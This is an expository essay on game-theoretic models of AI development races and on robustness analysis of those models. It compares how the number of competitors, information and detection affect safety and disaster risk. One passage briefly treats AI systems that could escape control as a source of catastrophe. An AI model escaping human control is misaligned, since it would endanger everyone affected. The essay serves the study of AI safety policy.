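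A quantity can also drop out because of how the modeller defined it. Detection has almost no effect in the short race because an unsafe developer who is caught loses only one round's sales. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the developer loses several rounds' sales, and the short-race results stayed the same, since the developer could still win the prize. If detection disqualified a developer from the prize instead, the chance of detection would matter a great deal. The formulas therefore show only that a penalty has to be large compared with the prize to have much effect, not that inspections are useless in a short race.

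### What the generality is worth and what remains to measure

Because the thresholds depend on so few details, one solution covers many races. The model gives the "X" in domain X no properties, and neither threshold refers to AI. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* points out that what people call the AI race is hundreds of races with different aims, some between companies and some between countries. One group may be building marketing software and another combining AI with military hardware. If both races are short and winner-takes-all, with the same speed factor and disaster risk, they belong in the same zone. Armstrong and colleagues likewise say that their model applies to other technology races in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage. A researcher studying a race for a new battery or drug can use either result without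 deriving it again.

The same generality means that neither model can explain what is special about AI. It also leaves the user to find out whether a given race meets the assumptions and what the remaining numbers are. For the model of Han and colleagues, the user has to establish whether the race is short, since a long race depends on different quantities and can have the opposite dilemma. The developers' beliefs about the race's length may matter more than the facts. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, notes that believing in a race can make it real through its consequences, even if there was no race to begin with. Developers who expect an enormous prize within two years will behave as if the race is short, even if the prize turns out to be decades away.

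In a short race, the user then needs the speed factor and the disaster risk, and small errors in either can change the zone. A 40% risk puts the race in the dilemma zone if unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, because the collective threshold is then 33%. If unsafe work is twice as fast, the threshold is 50%, and the same risk puts the race in the innovation zone. The first speed estimate therefore supports enforcing safety, while the second supports leaving developers alone. The disaster risk is also hard to estimate. Han observes that data on a technology's risk are usually limited, especially early in its development, when regulators would most like to have them.

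Armstrong and colleagues' formula has only two inputs, the capability gap and enmity, but both are hard to observe. The gap measures the leader's advantage relative to the delay that complete precautions would cause. Company accounts and published benchmarks may show that one developer is ahead, but not how its advantage compares with that delay. Without knowing what complete precautions would involve, we can't tell whether a two-month advantage is a gap of 0.2 or 0.02. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60% with a gap of 0.2 and 96% with a gap of 0.02.

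## Finding out which simplifications produce the result

Both baseline models make unrealistic assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, and Han and colleagues allow developers only three strategies. A conclusion from either model might come from the competition between developers, which the modeller wanted to study, or from one of these simplifications. In robustness analysis, a modeller tells the two apart by replacing the simplifications with different ones and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

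### Changing one assumption at a time

The analyst first lists every assumption used to derive the result, including unstated ones, and marks the tractability assumptions. The analyst then replaces these one at a time, solving the model again after each change and recording whether the conclusion holds, weakens or reverses. If two assumptions change at once and the conclusion changes, the analyst cannot tell which one was responsible. Substantial assumptions, such as the speed–safety trade-off, stay in place at this stage because they describe the mechanism under study.

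Han and colleagues tested their own model in this way. Their baseline assumes that a disaster ruins only the developer who caused it. In a variant, the disaster also destroys some or all of what a safe rival has earned. Both thresholds for a short race stay the same, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. But the variant changes the result for long races. In the previous section's example without detection, imitation favours conditional safety above a disaster risk of 25%. If the rival loses everything too, that threshold rises to 50%, which is also the risk above which safety is better for the developers as a group. Since there is no longer a gap between the two thresholds, the advice to encourage risk-taking in some long races no longer applies.

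The idea of checking results like this comes from Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." His example of a robust theorem, which he derived from three models, is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. In the first model, there are two separate habitats, and every type of organism has a tolerance curve of the same shape. In the second, the range of environments is continuous, and the curve can have any shape as long as the area under it stays the same. In both, Levins looked for the best possible population and ignored genes, so he added a third model with a single gene in two variants, where the rules of inheritance limit which populations can occur. The three models are false in different ways but lead to the same conclusion.

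He contrasted this with a fragile result, that species able to multiply faster have smaller populations on average. It follows from the logistic equation, in which a population $x$ grows at a rate $r$ towards a ceiling $K$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{rx(K-x)}{K}.$$

Another biologist, Egbert Leigh, had found the same result in a different model, one of predators and prey with no ceiling. But Levins traced both results to a side effect of how the models use $r$. A high $r$ makes a population grow faster when it is small and also crash faster when it is too large, and nobody had meant $r$ to represent crashes. He also pointed out that the result can reverse if outside predators remove a constant proportion $p$ of the population, which adds a term $-px$ to the equation. The population then settles at $K(1-p/r)$. With a ceiling of 1,000 and $p$ at 0.1, it settles at 500 if $r$ is 0.2 and at 800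 if $r$ is 0.5, so the species that multiplies faster has the larger population.

### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

The claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous is a good test for the procedure, because several groups have derived it from different models. Armstrong and colleagues derive it under three assumptions about what the teams know. The formula in the previous section applies when every team knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. They consider the last case because an organisation can know its staff and budget well without knowing how hard AI is to build or which approach will work.

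Let $n$ be the number of teams, $e$ their enmity and $\mu$ the maximum capability. When $\mu$ is large, teams usually differ in capability by more than precautions cost them, so cutting precautions rarely changes who wins. If nobody knows any capabilities, every team chooses the same safety level:

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{en}\right).$$

More teams mean less safety because a team's own recklessness can harm it only if it wins. A small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But with $n$ equally placed teams, it wins only one time in $n$, so the extra risk of disaster is less likely to affect it as $n$ grows.

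If each team knows only its own capability, $x$, its safety level is

$$s(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{x}{en-e+1}\right).$$

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | Two teams, $\mu = 1$ | Five teams, $\mu = 1$ | Two teams, $\mu = 5$ | Five teams, $\mu = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
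| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two when the maximum capability is 1, whatever the teams know, but safer than two when the maximum is 5 and each team knows only its own capability.

This reversal occurs because weak teams seldom beat four others, and Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case. Teams do not become more careful, since a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.67 against one rival and only 0.33 against four. With two teams, 9% of winners have cut their precautions, by a third on average. With five teams, 8% have, by a sixth on average. If everyone's capability is public, the risk depends on how close the runner-up is. Adding teams then raises the risk, because a close runner-up becomes more likely.

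In the short race of Han and colleagues, the collective threshold is the same for any number of developers, because safe and unsafe groups alike divide one prize among all their members. The imitation threshold for $N$ developers with a speed factor of $s$ is

$$r > 1-\frac{1}{N H_N s}, \qquad H_N = 1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}.$$

A safe developer gets one $N$th of the prize if the whole group is safe, and nothing otherwise. An unsafe developer shares the prize only with other unsafe developers, so its share ranges from one $N$th to the whole prize, and adding up these possibilities gives $H_N$. At a speed factor of 1.5, safety spreads above a disaster risk of 78% with two developers, 88% with three and 94% with five. Going from two developers to five therefore widens the dilemma zone from 33–78% to 33–94%.

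In a long race, whether the number of developers matters depends on the payoff entry questioned in the previous section. That entry spares conditionally safe developers the risk of disaster even while they copy an unsafe rival. Suppose the market is worth 6 per round, safety costs 1 and nobody detects unsafe work. With the entry as Han and colleagues wrote it, imitation favours conditional safety once the risk of disaster exceeds 17%, whether there are two developers or five. If conditionally safe developers bear the risk too, the threshold is 33% for two developers and 83% for five.

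### What a new competitor brings with it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

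Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms can do more safety work alongside their capability work.

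Dividing a fixed pool is a reasonable description of breaking up a large company or, in reverse, of a merger. It does not fit a new laboratory that arrives with its own investors and chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this second case, in which each laboratory keeps its own computing power however many others there are. Each laboratory devotes 5% of this power to safety, chooses how much to use for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. More research gets it to very powerful AI sooner, which improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but also increases the hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. A disaster at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

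Gan describes each laboratory's incentive by a hurdle, the reduction in total hazard that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. A higher hurdle means a faster race. For $N$ laboratories, the hurdle is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}.$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by coming a month later, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. $\Pi$ is the prize, and $B$ is the value of the business that each laboratory keeps even if it loses. The formula assumes that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard does not depend on the number of laboratories. Each laboratory then produces $1/N$ of the hazard, so when there are more laboratories, one laboratory's restraint protects it less. It also has more rivals to take the prize from. Both terms therefore rise with $N$.

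Gan's other treatment fixes the hazard of each laboratory, so that a fourth laboratory adds as much danger as each of the first three. Using three laboratories as the reference point, the hurdle becomes

$$3r+3\kappa\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB}.$$

The table gives Gan's results for an illustrative set of numbers. Where he does not report a hurdle, the table gives the one his formulas imply. Research cannot exceed 95%, because safety takes the other 5%.

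| Laboratories | Hurdle if total hazard is fixed (% a month) | Research share | Chance of disaster | Hurdle if hazard per laboratory is fixed (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 81% | 7.5 |

If total hazard is held fixed, going from two laboratories to four raises research's share of computing power from 11% to the maximum. If the hazard per laboratory is held fixed instead, the incentive to race peaks at three laboratories. An extra rival gives each laboratory more of the prize to compete for, but it also lowers the value of each laboratory's chance of the prize relative to the business that a disaster would destroy. Beyond three laboratories, the second effect is stronger.

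Under the second treatment, laboratories face the same hurdle whether there are two of them or five, so they choose the same research share, which is between 25% and 50% in Gan's figures. The chance of disaster is still higher with five laboratories (83% to 90%) than with two (51% to 60%), only because more laboratories can cause one. Gan finds that total risk rises with each laboratory added from one to five, but he presents this as a numerical result for his calibration, not a theorem.

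The right treatment depends on the kind of disaster. If each laboratory trains its own system, and any of those systems could escape control, each new laboratory adds a source of danger. If the danger comes mainly from a flaw in methods that every laboratory uses, five laboratories may be little more dangerous than two, and a fixed total is more accurate. Gan uses a fixed total as his baseline to isolate the effect on incentives, and does not estimate how much danger a real extra laboratory would add.

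### Which part of the claim survives

The statement "more competitors make the race more dangerous" combines a claim about how each developer behaves with a claim about the overall chance of disaster. The table compares the two claims across the models.

| Model | What a new competitor adds | Each developer | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, no capabilities known | Another randomly drawn capability | Takes more risk | Rises, unless precautions are still complete |
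| Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known | Another randomly drawn capability | Takes more risk for a given capability | Rises if capability matters little, falls if it matters a lot |
| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known | Another randomly drawn capability | The leader takes more risk, because its lead is usually smaller | Rises |
| Han and colleagues, short race | Another claimant to the same prize | Works unsafely up to a higher disaster risk | Rises for races between the old and new thresholds |
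| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No new resources | Shifts resources towards speed | Rises |
| Gan, total hazard fixed | Computing power | Does more research, up to the limit | Rises, up to the limit |
| Gan, hazard per laboratory fixed | Computing power and hazard | Does more research up to three laboratories, then less | Rises from one to five laboratories |

An extra competitor can change how careful each developer is and how large the overall risk is in opposite directions. When teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know only their own capability, an extra rival makes each of them more reckless, yet it can lower the overall risk by producing a more capable winner. When hazard is fixed per laboratory in Gan's model, a fourth laboratory makes each of the others slightly more cautious, yet the overall risk rises because one more laboratory could fail. A regulator who sees laboratories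 become more careful after a new one enters therefore can't conclude that the industry has become safer.

The finding that two developers take more risk than one is robust. A single team in Armstrong and colleagues' model would take complete precautions because it would gain nothing by cutting them. In Han and colleagues' short race, a developer working alone would cut corners only at disaster risks below 33%, compared with 78% when it has a rival. A single laboratory in Gan's model would run a 6% risk of disaster, compared with 53% for two when total hazard is fixed. The effect of adding a fourth or fifth competitor is more fragile, because it depends on what the newcomer brings, who can cause the disaster and what the developers know about one another. Most proposals to merge laboratories or restrict entry rely on this more fragile effect, since they concern an industry that already has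 several laboratories.

### Does knowing a rival's progress raise the risk?

Armstrong and colleagues call their other well-known result the curse of too much information. They state in their abstract that danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. The formulas support only some of this. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, but the next case adds only knowledge of their own. Once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when the maximum capability is 1, and raises it from 3.0% to 9.7% when the maximum is 5. The effect changes direction at a maximum of about 1.7.

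*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares the same three information conditions under a different rule for winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager assume that a lead makes winning more likely without guaranteeing it, and they vary how much a small lead matters. They find that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because rivals who learn that they are close race harder, while those who learn that they are far apart can ease off.

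Much of the danger of information in the older model comes from its rule for winning. Luck plays no part in that model, so the teams are uncertain about the outcome only because they don't know their capabilities. Full information removes that uncertainty. If two teams learn that their capabilities are exactly equal, each knows that the slightest cut in safety would win the race, and they keep undercutting each other until neither takes any precautions.

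Suppose instead that each team's score also includes some luck, equally likely to be any amount from 0 to a maximum. For two equally capable teams, luck affects the score in the same way as an unknown capability, so the formula for teams that know nothing still applies, with the maximum luck in place of $\mu$. At an enmity of 0.5, a maximum of 0.5 lets both teams keep half their precautions, and a maximum of 1 lets them keep all of them, even though each knows the other is equally capable.

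Luck makes close races much safer but uneven ones slightly more dangerous. With the same enmity and a known gap of 0.5, the leader is completely safe if there is no luck, since the follower has no reason to overtake. With luck of up to 1, the follower has a chance, so it cuts its safety to 0.83 and wins 22% of the time. This raises the risk of disaster from zero to 4%. Applying the information result to real laboratories therefore requires knowing how often the better-placed laboratory finishes first.

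The result also depends on what teams can do with information. Armstrong and colleagues let them use it only to choose a safety level. Bova and colleagues also let them sign a windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits, and find that firms often have a stronger reason to sign once they know one another's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose work Gan summarises, find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Publishing progress may therefore be helpful when teams can reach an agreement, even if it is harmful when they can't.

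### What agreement between models is worth

Robustness analysis shows which models lead to the same result. Philosophers disagree about whether that agreement is a reason to believe the result. Orzack and Sober raised the problem in their 1993 critique of Levins. If one of several models is known to be true, anything that follows from all of them must be true. But the models Levins had in mind are all known to be false, and it isn't obvious why several false models should count as evidence when one does not.

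In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argue that economists vary the tractability assumptions while keeping the substantial ones, which describe the causal mechanism. If a result survives several unrelated changes of this kind, it probably comes from the mechanism and not from an error introduced by one of the tractability assumptions. On this view, robustness supports a conditional statement such as "if developers can gain speed by cutting safety, a rival makes them cut more." Finding out whether developers can gain speed that way requires evidence from outside the models.

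Plutynski takes a similar position for genetics, where she describes robustness analysis as close to confirmation. One of her examples shows how a false model can be useful once there are data to compare it with. The geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated how often a species should acquire mutations that make no difference to survival. If these mutations arise at a rate $u$ per gene copy, a population of $N$ organisms produces $2Nu$ of them per generation, and each has a $1/(2N)$ chance of spreading to the whole population. Population size cancels, so the species should acquire them at rate $u$. Few mutations are perfectly neutral, but other geneticists compared fruit-fly species with the neutral prediction and took the mismatch as evidence of natural selection. A race model can provide the same kind of benchmark, but there are no observations of catastrophes to compare it with.

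Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova object in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that models of the same phenomenon are rarely independent. They share assumptions that nobody has replaced, often because nobody knows how to solve the model without them, and a result that survives every other change may still depend on these shared assumptions. In Levins's fragile example, for instance, two models agreed only because both used $r$ in the same unintended way. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness analysis helps scientists discover possible causes but does not confirm them. The race models of Han and colleagues, Bova and colleagues, and Gan all draw on a common source, since each cites Armstrong and colleagues, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed models would be.

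In *The Vanity of Rigour in Economics*, Nancy Cartwright worries about the structure a model needs before it yields any result. Economics has few general principles from which much follows, unlike physics, so economists specify an artificial world in detail, and their conclusions may hold only in worlds built that way. For example, the reversal in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where five teams can be safer than two, requires the teams' capabilities to be independent draws, so that the best of five tends to be better than the best of two. If all the laboratories hire from the same universities, buy the same chips and read the same papers, their capabilities will be similar, and extra teams will do little to raise the winner's capability.

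These objections weaken the case for trusting a result because models agree on it, but they do not apply when models disagree. If changing one assumption alone reverses a result, the result depends on that assumption, and it does not matter that the two models share all their others. Gan's two treatments of hazard are so informative because they differ in a single assumption. Robustness analysis of race models is therefore better at finding fragile results than at confirming robust ones.

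### The assumptions that race models share

The most important shared assumption is that going faster is more dangerous. Gan's model allows a partial test, because in it the danger of speed depends on how fast researchers learn about safety. Delay gives them time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems that are already running. If the learning rate is zero, only the longer exposure remains, so slowing down adds to the hazard at every research share, and even laboratories acting together would not slow down. All the conclusions that competition makes developers go too fast depend on the assumption that speed increases danger, and comparing race models with one another cannot support it.

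In their basic versions, the models also assume a prize that rivals cannot all win, even if coming second is worth something. If the technology spreads so quickly that no one keeps a lead, most of the reason to hurry disappears. Gan's own variant, in which every laboratory publishes its findings at once, removes the contest for the prize altogether.

In the baseline models, each developer is a single decision-maker with one goal. A real company contains investors, managers and engineers who may disagree about whether to release a system, and some of them can resign or speak to a regulator. The models also leave out decisions by governments, courts and insurers, although researchers sometimes add these when they study policy.

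Finally, Armstrong and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Gan all assume that the developers agree on how dangerous their choices are. Suppose instead that each developer estimates the risk for itself, partly by guesswork. The most optimistic of five developers will usually be more optimistic than the most optimistic of two, and the most optimistic developer is the most willing to cut precautions. Extra competitors would then make the winner more likely to underestimate the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams can lower the risk by producing a more capable winner, and differences in belief would work against this effect.

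## Adding realistic detail one feature at a time

Robustness analysis replaces one assumption with another. A modeller who wants more realism can also add a feature the baseline left out, such as time to react to a rival. Adding features one at a time shows how each one changes the result and how much harder it makes the model to solve and understand.

### Developers that compete in many races

In Han and colleagues' baseline, any developer is equally likely to race any other. In reality, a large company may compete in twenty markets and a start-up in one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) represents such differences with a network in which each link is a race between two developers. The copying rule now compares a developer's total payoff from all its races with that of a randomly chosen rival. The payoffs within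 each race stay the same, but every developer now works either always safely or always unsafely.

On a square grid, where each developer has four rivals, the results hardly differ from the baseline. On a scale-free network, most developers have a few rivals and a handful, called hubs, have very many. Unsafe work is much rarer on this network in the dilemma zone of a short race, where it would otherwise spread. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a short race still needs regulation, but for a narrower range of speeds and risks.

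The baseline payoffs suggest how hubs could have this effect. In the earlier example of a short race with a 60% risk of disaster, two safe developers earn 0.5 each, two unsafe ones earn 0.3 each, and an unsafe developer earns 0.6 against a safe one. A hub with 20 safe rivals therefore earns 12 if it works unsafely and 10 if it works safely. But its rivals have only a few races each, so they earn far less than the hub and tend to copy it. Once they copy an unsafe hub, its earnings fall to 6, while a safe hub still earns 10, so more developers copy safe hubs than unsafe ones.

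This reasoning depends on adding up payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's total payoff by its number of races, the results nearly return to the baseline. A safe hub then earns 0.5 per race, and a small unsafe developer with safe rivals earns 0.6, so the hub is no longer worth copying. The total is the better measure if a company can enter another market without weakening its position in the others. If it has to spread the same engineers over all of them, the average may be better, and unequal connections would then do little to reduce the need for regulation.

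Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers always work safely, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In a short race, unsafe work fell sharply as the hubs were converted and much less after that. In a long race, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone work safely. This happened even at low risks, where developers would have earned more by working unsafely. A regulator that targets the biggest company therefore gets a large effect for little effort, but it needs to know whether the race is short or long.

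In the baseline model, the limits of the dilemma zone can be calculated from the speed factor with formulas. Those formulas no longer work on a scale-free network, so Cimpeanu and colleagues have to simulate up to about a thousand developers and count how many work unsafely. The simulations also represent a large industry, so they are of little use for understanding a race between three or four laboratories that all compete with one another.

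### Time to see a rival stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' baseline, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down because another has. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give two firms time to react. Each advances at the same speed until it decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, that risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

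Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm that is level with its rival can compare the hazard with the rate at which further development would raise its profits if the rival stood still. If another month would raise profits by 2% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the hazard equals the rate of profit growth, each firm prefers to stop if the other does too. The first firm to stop can expect its rival to follow, because the rival will see it stop and find that continuing alone is not worth the risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms never develop the technology past this point in equilibrium.

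A laboratory in the two-laboratory table had no such influence, because its rival could not see its choice in time to respond. Once the model includes reactions, competitors can stop without a treaty. They may still stop later than they should, because each firm decides as if its rival's technology had stopped improving and so overestimates what it will gain from continuing.

The result depends on fast detection and mutual trust. If each firm learns only after a long delay that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With short delays, both eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they can go past the earlier limit by an amount that shrinks as the average delay gets shorter.

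To study trust, Fudenberg and Koh narrow their model to the case where both firms would want to stop from the outset if they could trust each other. They then suppose that a firm's rival might be the kind that never stops. If firms consider this likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they consider it very unlikely, two rational firms almost always stop. In between, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster detection can do harm in this middle range. It means a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only still faster detection restores it.

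### Choosing a speed while safety advances

Stopping for good is an extreme choice, and in *Racing to Ruin* nobody learns to make a given technology safer. In September 2026, the same two economists released a second model, which adds a choice of speed and progress in safety. Its safety threshold is the highest capability that people know how to handle safely, and it rises at a fixed speed $g$, below the firms' top speed of 1. The hazard is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, and rises with the firm's distance above it. Firms that are both at the threshold can either pace, which means developing at speed $g$ and staying safe, or race at top speed.

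A firm with capability $A$ and a rival with capability $A'$ earns profits proportional to

$$e^{\alpha A-\beta A'}.$$

Each unit of its own capability raises profits at the rate $\alpha$, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at the rate $\beta$. If both firms race, their profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ a year. If both pace, profits grow at only $g(\alpha-\beta)$. With a discount rate of $r$, a stream of profits that starts at 1 and grows at a rate $k$ is worth $1/(r-k)$, and a constant hazard $\lambda$ reduces this to $1/(r-k+\lambda)$. Pacing and racing together are therefore equally good when

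$$\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} = \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \lambda=(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

In the model, the hazard can rise as the firms move further above the threshold. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does, so it can replace $\lambda$ in the formula.

Suppose $g$ is 0.5 and $\alpha-\beta$ is 0.04. Profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race and 2% if both pace. An effective hazard of 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2% a year, exactly cancels the two percentage points of growth that racing adds.

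This calculation compares both firms racing with both firms pacing, but an equilibrium also depends on what one firm could gain by acting alone. When the effective hazard is below 2% a year, pacing cannot last, because a firm that starts racing runs the same risk as if both raced and earns at least as much. Above 2%, pacing can last, but so can racing, because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth from its own capability while its rival's progress continues to hurt it. If $\alpha$ is 0.10 and $\beta$ is 0.06, a firm that slows down alone loses five percentage points of growth. When both firms slow down, each gets three of those points back because its rival advances more slowly. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard reaches $(1-g)\alpha$, which is 5% a year here.

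With these numbers, racing is the only equilibrium below 2%, racing and pacing are both equilibria between 2% and 5%, and pacing is the only equilibrium above 5%. In the middle range, both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of the economists' examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. If the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader should slow down.

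Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace give up less growth. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the limits of the middle region fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%. But if safety starts so far behind that the leader is well above the threshold, the leader prefers to race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing the hazard for too long.

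### Progress that stays hidden

A laboratory can use a new system internally for months before anyone outside knows about it. The economists' second model includes this as a fixed delay between building a system and releasing it. Rivals see only released systems, so a firm can race in secret, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lead that the rival cannot close.

In the middle region, pacing continues only if this delay is short enough. The table applies the economists' formula to the previous example, with a discount rate of 12% a year and a constant hazard above the threshold.

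| Hazard per year | Equilibria with no delay | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Racing only | Pacing cannot last |
| 2.1% | Racing and pacing | 4 months |
| 2.5% | Racing and pacing | 1.8 years |
| 3% | Racing and pacing | 3.9 years |
| 4% | Racing and pacing | 10 years |
| 6% | Pacing only | Any delay |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Firms then have little to lose from a race, so even a small secret lead is tempting. At a hazard of 4%, the danger of the race that would follow deters firms even if they learn of each other's progress very late. The numbers of years depend on the invented growth and discount rates, but the pattern follows from the formula.

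Openness can therefore make this race safer despite the curse of too much information, because it lets each firm check that its rival is still pacing.

The version with hidden progress assumes that only released systems can cause a disaster, so secret racing adds no risk until release. If an unreleased system could cause a disaster, secret racing would be riskier for the laboratory doing it, which might discourage it, but it would also endanger everyone before anyone could respond. The model cannot show which effect would be larger. The economists also use a weaker definition of equilibrium here, one that does not require every threat to be credible. Under that definition, racing is an equilibrium at any level of risk once there is a delay, so the table's last column shows when pacing is possible but not when it will happen.

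### Waiting to learn, from ahead or behind

The firms in the pacing model make safety progress at a steady rate without investing in it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two countries learn at random, so one can get ahead and the other may catch up. Each country has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has the same chance of moving up a level. It can wait, or build and use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. More capable versions are more likely to win the race. At levels 1 and 2, a country that uses the most capable version it can build has a higher risk of disaster than one that uses a version it understands better. A country at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

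The payoffs are 0 for winning, $-1$ for a disaster and $-e$ for losing, where $e$ is enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose both countries are at level 2. If both wait until one has mastered the technology, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects $-e/2$. One of them considers a single attempt with the less capable version, which it understands well. The attempt has a probability $m$ of ending the race, which includes a probability $d$ of disaster. Winning would improve the country's payoff by $e/2$, and a disaster would worsen it by $1-e/2$. The average gain is

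$$(m-d)\frac{e}{2}-d\left(1-\frac{e}{2}\right)=\frac{me}{2}-d.$$

Waiting is therefore an equilibrium when $me \le 2d$. With an enmity of 0.5 and a disaster risk of 1%, neither country makes an attempt that has at most a 4% chance of ending the race. This condition matches the one Stafford and colleagues give for a race with no risk.

When $me$ is higher, countries that are level use the weaker version at a risk of 1%. A country that is behind can use the same version only at the limit of its knowledge, where the risk might be 11%. It takes that risk only if enmity and the chance of success are both high. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the country can then compete with far less risk. Otherwise it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous, because two countries then make attempts instead of one.

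In Armstrong and colleagues' baseline with known capabilities, a close race is always the most dangerous. Stafford and colleagues let the laggard win while still behind, which reverses this result for some races. A third country that wants to make the race safer might therefore need to help the laggard catch up in some races and help the leader pull away in others.

They also find that safer technology can raise the overall risk, as it did in the two-laboratory example. In one calculation, with enmity set at 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which nobody uses the most capable version before mastering the technology if that version has a disaster risk above 20%. When the risk is below 17%, both countries always use the most capable version they can build. A research programme that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make the race more dangerous, but a much larger cut could make it safer.

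These answers are less exact than those from the baseline. Stafford and colleagues prove that above some value of $me$, the laggard makes the race more dangerous than a tie, but they give only a range for that value. The proof holds only when learning is very slow or very fast and the disaster risks lie within certain limits. For many other values, they rely on numerical calculations.

### A disaster that falls on both sides

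A shared disaster might seem to give both sides a reason to hold back, and a bigger disaster a stronger one. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not once a race is under way. Two countries are close to deploying AGI, and each has to decide whether to go first. The system costs $I$ to deploy and is worth $V$ to the winner. It is safe with probability $q$, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each country $D$. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

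$$\text{Leader: } qV-(1-q)D-I, \qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-q)D.$$

The expected cost of a disaster, $(1-q)D$, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice. The country prefers to lead when $V$ is above $I/q$, but leading has a positive expected payoff only when $V$ is above $(I+(1-q)D)/q$. Between these two values, each country would rather lead than follow, even though its expected payoff from leading is negative. Tan calls this range the suicide region.

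If $I$ is 10, $q$ is 0.8 and $D$ is 100, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If $D$ rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 262.5. A worse disaster therefore does not delay deployment, but it makes deployment a mistake in more cases.

The cancellation depends on what happens when a country waits. In Tan's payoffs, its rival then deploys for certain, with the same risk. Suppose instead that there is a probability $w$ that nobody deploys, and that this outcome is worth 0. Waiting now avoids some of the danger, and a country prefers to deploy only when

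$$V>\frac{I+w(1-q)D}{q}.$$

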